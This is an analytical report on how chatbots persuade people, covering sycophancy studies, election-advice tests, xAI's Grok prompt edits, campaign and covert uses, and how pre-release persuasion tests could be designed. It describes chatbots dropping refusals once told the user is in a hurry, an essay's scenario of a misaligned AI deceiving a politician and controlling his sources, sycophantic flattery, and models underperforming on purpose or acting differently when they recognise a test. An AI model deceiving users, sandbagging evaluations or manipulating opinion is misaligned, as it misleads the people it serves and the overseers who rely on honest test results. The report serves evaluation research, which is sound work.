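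People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. They also became more willing to act on its advice. These changes occurred in all three groups, two of which used personalised versions, and personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness. After the first session, people using either personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. The version with a memory had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

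People in all three groups revealed more about themselves over the days, but the increase was faster among those whose chatbot had a memory. The groups showed no such difference in how much people said they had disclosed. In a later task, the memory group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions than the group with no personalisation, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not planned to test either outcome, and with so many comparisons a few differences will appear by chance.

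By the end, people in the memory group and the group with no personalisation had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People in the questionnaire group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. But everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so they had no comparison group that spent the week without one. Some of the change might come from thinking about relationships for five days or from answering the same questions repeatedly. The researchers had also seen the chatbot escalate the emotional content of some conversations in a pilot, and they rewrote its instructions to prevent that. We can therefore learn little from the main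 experiment about how personalisation works in a sycophantic chatbot, which could use what it knows of someone's opinions to agree with them more precisely.

### Slant in ordinary answers

A chatbot can also influence people who ask it for plain information. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment on summaries of historical events that a chatbot wrote without being asked to slant them. According to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*, GPT-4o's summaries moved readers towards more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's entries on the same events did. The study had 1,912 participants. The researchers attribute the difference to leanings in the model's training data. The experiment doesn't establish which text is closer to neutral, since Wikipedia may have a slant of its own.

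A chatbot's slant can affect shopping as well as politics. TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* reports that people in an experiment at the University of California San Diego were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries often made the reviews sound more positive, a change that shoppers cannot detect if they read only the summary.

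### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

Requests for voting advice are rare in Anthropic's data, but the people who make them may have few other sources of information. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report from the eve of the midterm elections, covers how chatbots answer these requests. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the findings.

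NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined at first to recommend candidates. Telling the chatbot that the user was in a hurry was often enough to change that. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates suited to their views, but none gave the independent one.

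OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit these answers and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. That is a fair point about how often it happens, but many voters are in a hurry, and telling a chatbot so is not a sophisticated trick. Anthropic argued that Claude's lists only applied the criteria in the prompts. Printed voter guides do much the same. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had given an AI a video of a school board forum and asked which candidate suited him best. Such help is useful if the facts are right and the voter really chose the criteria.

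McQue also reported on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done some of the testing through its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the developer interface and the public version and found them similar.

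An earlier study by Forum AI found a higher error rate, with factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That study covered election news more broadly, so the two figures do not show that chatbots improved between May and October. Voters can also miss correct information when a chatbot doesn't point them to it. ChatGPT and Google's AI sent people to authoritative election information less than half the time in tests described in States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*.

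Chatbots may also reflect voters' own views back at them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries that a chatbot will pick out information that supports a voter's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian in the same report who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, called it "a people pleaser". In that conversation, however, ChatGPT also told him that one Senate candidate had published little about immigration, and it declined to assume that she held her party's usual positions.

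Nobody has yet measured how strong this mirroring is. A team led partly from MIT has been collecting chatbots' election answers, which can vary by user. The team thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. NPR's lists fit Batista's description, but a chatbot that matches candidates to a voter's stated priorities would produce similar lists without any flattery. Researchers could distinguish flattery from matching by having users of different parties give a chatbot the same priorities and checking whether its recommendations change.

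### What a test of instructed persuasion would miss

The standard persuasion experiment would probably have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. In that experiment, researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue, which suppresses the tendency to agree with users that caused the trouble. Removing that instruction would not be enough, because these experiments usually measure the average opinion. Suppose five people rate the tram at 70 and five at 30, and a sycophantic chatbot makes each group surer of its view, so that they end at 75 and 25. Everyone has moved five points, but the average is still 50, so the experiment would show no effect.

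Emotional reliance and growing delusions take many exchanges to develop, often over days, whereas most persuasion experiments consist of one short conversation with a volunteer. Researchers would also miss the slant in GPT-4o's historical summaries if they told the model which side to take. Such a test can count false claims, as the large British experiment did, but only in arguments about policy, so it would not catch a chatbot giving the wrong registration deadline. Nor would it show that a chatbot stops refusing to recommend candidates when the user is in a hurry.

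Dropping persuasion from its framework probably doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the problem with its April update nine days later. In every test it had been using, such as persuading another model to donate money, OpenAI told the model to persuade, and the update could have passed them all.

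## Who could use chatbots to persuade the public?

OpenAI's April 2025 update made its chatbot flatter users unintentionally. But anyone who sets out to persuade the public deliberately through a chatbot needs some control over what the chatbot writes and some way of getting it in front of people. Only the owner of a popular chatbot has both.

### The developer or its owner

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok then answered questions about video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received a reply about the same subject. She concluded that someone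 had written the response into Grok, because chatbots normally vary their answers and Grok kept making nearly identical points.

It was clumsy as persuasion. Grok's replies mostly forced the subject on people without arguing a side, and its reply to Golbeck described the claim as "highly controversial". Its replies on X are also public, so users could compare them within hours. Someone using a chatbot in private sees only their own conversation, and would find it much harder to tell whether an odd answer was a one-off or the result of a company's instruction.

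xAI took nearly two days to explain itself. It said that the change broke its policies and had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI also announced a round-the-clock monitoring team but did not explain how one person could have had such access unnoticed. The change was the second such case. In February, Grok had been instructed to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, which an xAI co-founder also blamed on an employee acting alone.

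xAI's deliberate changes probably mattered more. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

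A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the system prompt caused most of the slant. An owner can therefore slant a chatbot's answers in an afternoon, at almost no cost, but not precisely. Grok praised Adolf Hitler in early July after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

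Publishing the prompts has been only a partial check. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that wording xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, showed that Grok's prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects there in September. Either the prompts had not changed in ten months or, as seems more likely, the company had stopped publishing the changes. xAI had still disclosed more than some rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced models. Published prompts also don't show any slant that a company introduces through training.

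No technical obstacle stops a chatbot's owner from secretly instructing it to sway users' opinions. The limits are the risk that staff, journalists or users will notice and the weakness of the method. A hidden instruction barely moved opinions in an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

### Advertisers

Since February 2026, advertisers have been able to buy space beside ChatGPT's answers, though they cannot edit its instructions. By late August, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its announcement *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Seven weeks later, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see advertisements, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个*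 (2026). Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising. By then, Meta had already begun using conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI's central rule is that advertisements do not influence answers. It has promised to label them, keep them visibly separate from answers, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching advertisements, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and propose candidates. Because the two run separately, a delay in finding an advertisement does not hold up the reply.

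This design keeps advertisers out of the chatbot's answer, but the conversation still determines which products they can advertise. Someone who spends ten minutes describing a bad back and a small budget gives an advertiser's system far more information than someone who searches for "mattress". They also see the ad while they are deciding what to buy.

The larger worry is that advertising will appear within chatbots' answers. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan tested this on 179 people, using a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred the replies that hid them. In the San Diego experiment on product reviews, a chatbot's more positive summaries made people more likely to say they would buy, which suggests that slanting a product's description may be enough to influence buyers.

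Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but outsiders have to take its word. They could check part of it by putting the same shopping questions to ChatGPT through accounts with and without advertising. If the accounts with advertising favoured advertisers more, the rule would have failed. Matching recommendations wouldn't rule out a slant, because the same models serve both kinds of account. The rule will also be harder to apply to the "business-sponsored agents" that OpenAI began testing with some American advertisers in September, because an agent sponsored by a company may not give independent answers at all.

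### Business customers and political campaigns

A business customer has almost as much control over its own chatbot as the developer has. It pays for access to a model, writes the system prompt and supplies the material. But it lacks an audience, and in 2026 American campaigns tried to find one by text message.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, even though he is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local support. Such a chatbot works from material the campaign has approved. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

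Political campaigns use chatbots to text voters. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 by July 2026. The total number of campaigns using such services is unknown because many prefer to keep quiet, partly to protect their methods and partly because they are unsure how voters would react.

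The largest well-documented case is from the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message said it came from a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 people replied, or about 0.9%.

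Vendors' own figures need careful reading. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both could be true if the company texted each person several times, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations, but a campaign that plans for 10% may get fewer conversations than it expects.

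Taylor won easily, but nobody measured whether the chatbot affected votes. A simple test would have been to leave out a random tenth of the list, then survey both groups after the election. But under 1% of people replied, so any difference across the whole list would be tiny and hard to detect, unless the first message had an effect of its own. For now, the clearest benefit to campaigns may be the information chatbots collect from each voter, which campaigns use to shape later messages.

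Some of the strongest objections come from people in the texting business. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, even with a disclaimer. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, warns that voters can lead a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men sell competing services, but Rifkin's warning gives campaigns a practical reason to restrict their chatbots to approved material, which may make them less persuasive than the ones in laboratory experiments.

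### Covert operators

Covert operators hide who is behind their messages. They can usually get access to a chatbot by opening an ordinary account with a developer or running an open-weight model on their own machines. But they also need believable accounts on platforms run by others, and readers who pay attention to those accounts.

The influence operations that developers have caught mostly used chatbots for writing. In May 2024, OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing and translating posts. In April 2025, Anthropic described a more advanced case, in which a commercial operator with several political clients used Claude to manage the accounts of more than 100 invented people on X and Facebook and decide when each should comment on, like or share other users' posts. The accounts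 interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

These reports are useful evidence about operators' methods but poor evidence about the scale of their activity, because a developer sees only the operators it catches on its own service. It can usually see what they wrote, but not whether anyone believed it. Most people who read such posts are not talking with a chatbot, so the large effects found in laboratory conversations may not apply to them.

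The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView came closer to conversation. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in reply to people who had posted opinions there. The forum's users award a mark called a delta to comments that change their view, and the researchers used these to measure persuasion. They compared three versions of the AI. The first used only the person's post. The second also used another model's guesses about the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The researchers had trained the third on comments that had earned deltas.

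The accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters, depending on the version. The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected an AI was writing. The comparison with humans is loose, because the team did not randomly assign posts to AI and human commenters, and many people on the forum comment without much effort. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in public that day, so it doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.

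The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and made it public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The invented identities made this worse, because someone discussing sexual violence might have confided in or deferred to a "victim" who did not exist. Trying to persuade people this way is wrong even if nobody changes their mind.

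The researchers replied that telling people would have ruined the experiment, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The defence has some merit, because a hostile government would not ask for consent either, and somebody should know what such a government could achieve. But the team could have tested the AI's arguments without having it claim to be a rape victim. Leaving out the lies would also have shown how much of the effect depended on them.

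### People who shape what chatbots read

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so anyone who can publish a page that the search finds can influence the answer without access to the model.

Strategists in both parties are trying to work out how to change what chatbots say about candidates, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool that tracks what chatbots do and don't tell people about candidates. Run for Something, a progressive group, built it after wondering what ChatGPT was saying about the roughly 400 candidates it had endorsed. Much of this work is harmless or even helpful. If ChatGPT says a candidate has published little on immigration, the candidate can publish something about it, and voters will get a better answer.

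The size of this audience is uncertain. NOTUS cites an estimate by Evertune, a marketing company, that chatbots receive 650,000 political prompts a week. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information. If both figures were right, roughly 20 million adults would each send about one political prompt every seven months. Evertune's estimate is probably much too low, at least for the weeks before an election.

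In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, with web search on. It told them to give one name and not hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Democrat named | 1,082 | 86 |
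| Republican named | 29 | 952 |

If a model has to choose one candidate, even a very slight preference for the Democrat in every race would lead it to pick the Democrat every time, so the 97% figure measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that even in heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67.

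Grok's search results included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The voter guide did not necessarily produce the Republican picks, because a model that already leaned to the right might choose search terms that lead to conservative pages. Parikh considers the choice of search terms the more important finding. In a later run, the researchers switched search off and listed the candidates by name and party. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in only 43. Because the researchers changed both the search setting and the wording of the question, the run does not show how much each affected the answers.

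OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for software developers, and that ChatGPT itself declines to recommend candidates. ChatGPT and the Grok app both refused to answer at first, but Parikh used simple prompts to get recommendations from them, and these largely matched the earlier results. Business customers also build their chatbots on the developer interface, so those chatbots may recommend candidates even if ChatGPT declines.

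Whoever writes a web page about a county judgeship race could supply most of a chatbot's answer about it, because there may be only a few such pages. A partisan page has less influence in a Senate race, where it competes with thousands of others.

### The model itself

Some researchers also worry that a model itself could acquire an aim nobody intended and persuade people in order to pursue it. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this case using the example of an imaginary politician whose AI assistant falsely claims that a trusted adviser is working against him.

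In this argument, the politician has good reason to believe the assistant because it has been right many times. When he once ignored its warning, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and his approval rating collapsed. But he has less independent evidence than he thinks. His staff use the same AI to write their memos, a think tank used it for a critical report, and when he asks for the case against the claim, the assistant gives him the weakest version. Every source that seems to confirm the lie leads back to the same system. Officials who insist on checking everything will work more slowly than those who don't, and may lose out to them. On this account, the AI persuades through its record of good advice and its control over what people see, and hardly needs to be eloquent.

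People affected by an AI's lie might expose it, or a competing AI might. According to the essay, this probably would not be enough, since people often keep false beliefs after others correct them, and competing systems may not be able to see one another's lies. Its suggestions are to have competing systems check each other and to keep copies of one AI from coordinating through a large shared memory.

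The first steps of the argument have some support. Governments are adopting these systems. In January 2026, for example, the American defence secretary announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Experiments also show that people struggle to recognise a chatbot's false claims. The eight-week experiment is weak evidence against the argument, because the politician in the argument is asking for advice and means to act on it.

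The essay assumes an AI that is already trying to make people believe specific falsehoods, because its training went wrong or someone tampered with it, and argues about what would follow. There is almost no evidence for this assumption. No public case shows a chatbot in ordinary use carrying out its own plan to change what the public believes. GPT-4o's flattery was unintended, but no one has identified a further goal that it served. Much of the argument would still apply if a person, rather than the AI, wanted to spread the falsehoods. If an owner secretly changed the system prompt of an assistant that officials relied on, the assistant's record of good advice would still make the lie more credible. Such a change can take a single edit, as it did for the xAI employee.

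## What should a persuasion test before release measure?

A developer cannot know who will use its model to persuade the public, so a test before release has to cover what the model could do for any user, as well as what it does unprompted. A reassuring result on one measure may not carry over to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than material written without AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Three months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model would argue for almost anything the researchers asked, including mass murder and child sexual abuse. Both results can be right, because Google measured the model's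 effect on people, while Kowal and colleagues measured how readily it would attempt persuasion.

### Trials with people

Akbulut and colleagues later published the method behind Google's test, which covers money and health as well as politics. In the finance trials, people thought they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a chatbot that secretly favoured one of them, and divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health trials, people chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus to try one.

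The chatbot did best against the control groups' cards in finance, less well in politics and worst in health. In health, the version told not to deceive people strengthened their existing opinions less than the cards did. The health cards may have been unusually convincing because they were made to look like reviews from a focus group, and people also found the health chatbot repetitive. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its model only on British voters would therefore know little about its effect on Indian investors.

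People tended to change their opinions and behaviour less after conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more after those in which it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has released its materials so that others can repeat the trials, but warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

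Asking people how persuasive a message seems is cheaper than measuring its actual effect. According to Chen and five co-authors, OpenAI based its persuasion rating for o1 mainly on such judgments. They object that people's impressions of a message rarely match its effect.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers planning a trial first decide how small an effect they want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Each group then needs about 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 1.96 comes from the 5%, the 0.84 comes from the 80%, and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

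| What the trial has to detect | Effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of one openly persuasive conversation, as measured by Velez and colleagues | 0.36 | About 120 |
| A new model that is a quarter more persuasive than that | 0.09 | About 2,000 |
| The effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | About 14,000 |

It is easy to show that a chatbot persuades people at all. Showing that it is more persuasive than its predecessor takes about 16 times as many people, because the difference between the two chatbots is a quarter the size of the new one's overall effect.

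A trial needs fewer people if it also asks for their opinions before the conversation. Most of the spread in final answers comes from differences that already existed, and researchers can subtract the part that the earlier answers predict. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is r, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%, so the 14,000 falls to about 2,600 and the 2,000 to under 400. With a correlation of 0.7, the trial still needs about half as many people. Chen and colleagues used earlier answers in this way.

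The eight-week experiment suggests how much precision a test can gain by asking people for their views beforehand. Its stealth and control groups had 2,528 people between them, which would give a margin of error of about 0.08 SD either way without any adjustment. Velez and colleagues reported about 0.035 SD, roughly what adjusting for the earlier answers would produce if their correlation with the later ones were 0.9. One drawback of asking beforehand is that the question may alert people to the subject or make them want to stay consistent.

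Google found no significant increase in persuasiveness, but it had too few data points to settle the question before release. Kowal and colleagues point out that, on one measure, the average odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model is more persuasive. That is a reasonable guess, but a trial this imprecise is also compatible with no change.

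### Simulated listeners

Testers can use a second model in place of the person, which makes tests cheap and lets them cover topics too dangerous to try on people. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports two such tests of ten models. In the first, each model tried to reverse a simulated voter's opinion and succeeded in 82% to 99% of cases. In the second, each tried to manipulate a vote and succeeded in 65% to 94%.

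These percentages are easy to misread because any movement in the intended direction, however small, counted as success in the first test. The voters were all language models, yet the online summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, presents the figures as evidence of the potential for "large-scale opinion influence". The laboratory also trained two small models to resist persuasion. The average shift in one of them fell from 3.56 to 1.34 on the laboratory's scale, with the same persuaders. A success rate against a simulated listener therefore depends heavily on how the listener was trained.

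There is poor evidence that simulated tests rank models correctly, though they could do so even if their percentages mean little. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate of the ten models in the Shanghai opinion test but the highest in the voting test. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, real people moved much further after talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after talking to Grok 4. The opinion test also ranked Claude above Grok, but the voting test narrowly put Grok ahead.

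Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models, with the same simulated listener and the same judge wherever a test needed one. Seven different models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. The smallest models were poor persuaders in most tests. Among the five most capable models, which matter most for safety, the average correlation was zero, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had found that rankings of six models on manipulation did not carry over from one task to another.

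Simulated listeners can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in Gemini's conversations with simulated participants than in its conversations with people. A simulated test is still useful for comparing two versions of a model with the same simulated listener. A sudden jump in persuasiveness between versions would be a reason to run a trial with people.

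### Willingness to try

In 2025, Kowal and colleagues used their Attempt to Persuade Eval to test whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. They found that models which always refused to help with a crime would often argue that someone should commit it. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none of the clearly harmful requests for persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

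The success of GPT and Claude shows that developers can train models to refuse extreme requests. We can infer little about politics from it, because the same two models refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Gemini's attempt rate also depends on its settings. Kowal and colleagues measured a rate of about 25% on the setting that makes it reason longer before answering, compared with about 90% on the low setting. A developer that tested only the longer-reasoning setting would greatly underestimate the attempt rate on the low one.

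According to King, Google tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety separately from its manipulation trials. If so, the safeguard tests either missed this kind of request or did not lead Google to fix the problem before release.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of willingness that is closer to ordinary politics. The test used 300 harmful requests, such as those for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as those for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

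Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which somebody builds up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These are good scores for a single attempt, but the same person can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of succeeding, somebody who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^10). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic adds monitoring and a system prompt after release, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much persistence could matter.

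### Safeguards on and off

Before launching Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards and safety training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many tasks there were or whether anyone would have found the campaigns convincing.

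If Anthropic had tested only the version with safeguards, it could not have told whether the model was unwilling to run a campaign or unable to. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that scores on academic tests have the same problem. In one test, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly, mostly because it corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, the simulated listener gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 declined the task, openly or indirectly, in 84% of its paragraphs. GPT-5.6 Sol may have argued mainly for the falsehoods that were easiest to believe, which would have raised its 91% figure. Still, a regulator who saw only the overall score would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the least persuasive models, when it was one of the most persuasive.

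A developer can measure a model's persuasive ability by testing a version from before the final safety training. That result indicates what somebody could do with the model after getting round its safeguards, while testing the finished version indicates what ordinary users will encounter. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards matters more, because users can retrain the model to remove them.

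A model may persuade less well than it can even with its safeguards off. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the instruction to rely on facts made some models more persuasive and others less, so testers need to try several instructions and report the strongest result.

A model that recognises a test might also hide its ability or behave unusually well. The Shanghai laboratory summarises earlier experiments in which researchers told models to aim for a particular score on a knowledge test. Models that reasoned well and followed instructions closely were better at deliberately underperforming. The experiments don't show that models do this without being told to.

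The Attempt to Persuade Eval tells the model that it is in a research study. When Kowal and colleagues removed that statement, along with an instruction telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on the clearly harmful topics fell to 75%. Telling Gemini about the study evidently did not make it cautious, though another model might respond differently. Developers could make tests harder to recognise by modelling them on real conversations. After release, they could check whether the model tries to persuade as rarely in ordinary use as it did in the test.

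### A plan for testing

Chen et al. divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most tests before release measure only acceptance, so a fuller plan would also measure whether people are exposed to the message and the chatbot's propensity to persuade.

| Question | Test | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model take a side or manipulate, asked and unasked? | Automated conversations with the release version, including ordinary requests for advice | Thousands of conversations for every version |
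| How far can it move people? | Trial with people, safeguards off, against its predecessor and an older model that stays the same | About 2,000 people per group, fewer with opinions measured beforehand |
| How much do the safeguards reduce this? | The same trial with the release version | One more group |
| How many people will meet it? | Counts of relevant subjects in conversations with the predecessor, then a small staged release | Existing records, then volunteers |

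The trial should record what people do as well as what they think, and count the chatbot's false claims and manipulative cues. The topics should reflect the chatbot's likely uses, so a general-purpose one would need to be tested on at least politics, money and health.

Suppose 20% of a city's chatbot users ask about the tram before the referendum. The chatbot argues for the tram in 5% of those conversations, and each time it does, the person moves by 9 points. The average shift across all users is 0.20 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.09 points. If an update makes the chatbot argue for the tram in half of those conversations, the average rises to 0.9 points. A test of capability alone would show no change, because the model is no better at persuading. The developer would need to report the 9-point shift separately, because it is the effect on a person who asks for advice and gets a one-sided answer.

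Outsiders who want to use the model have to find their own audience. Chen et al. measured the cost of this by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of mind, as in their survey experiments, each persuaded voter costs $74. A new model twice as persuasive would halve that cost but would not make people more willing to talk. In a second campaign, which offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent at least two messages.

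### Where a threshold could sit

A threshold at human-level persuasiveness would no longer distinguish between leading models, though it would be the easiest to explain. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, a chatbot was already more persuasive in text than champion debaters.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual rise in persuasive power. If every release is 10% more persuasive than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, and a trial of ordinary size will probably miss it. But after five such releases, the model is 61% more persuasive than the original. Including the same older model in every trial would reveal the trend.

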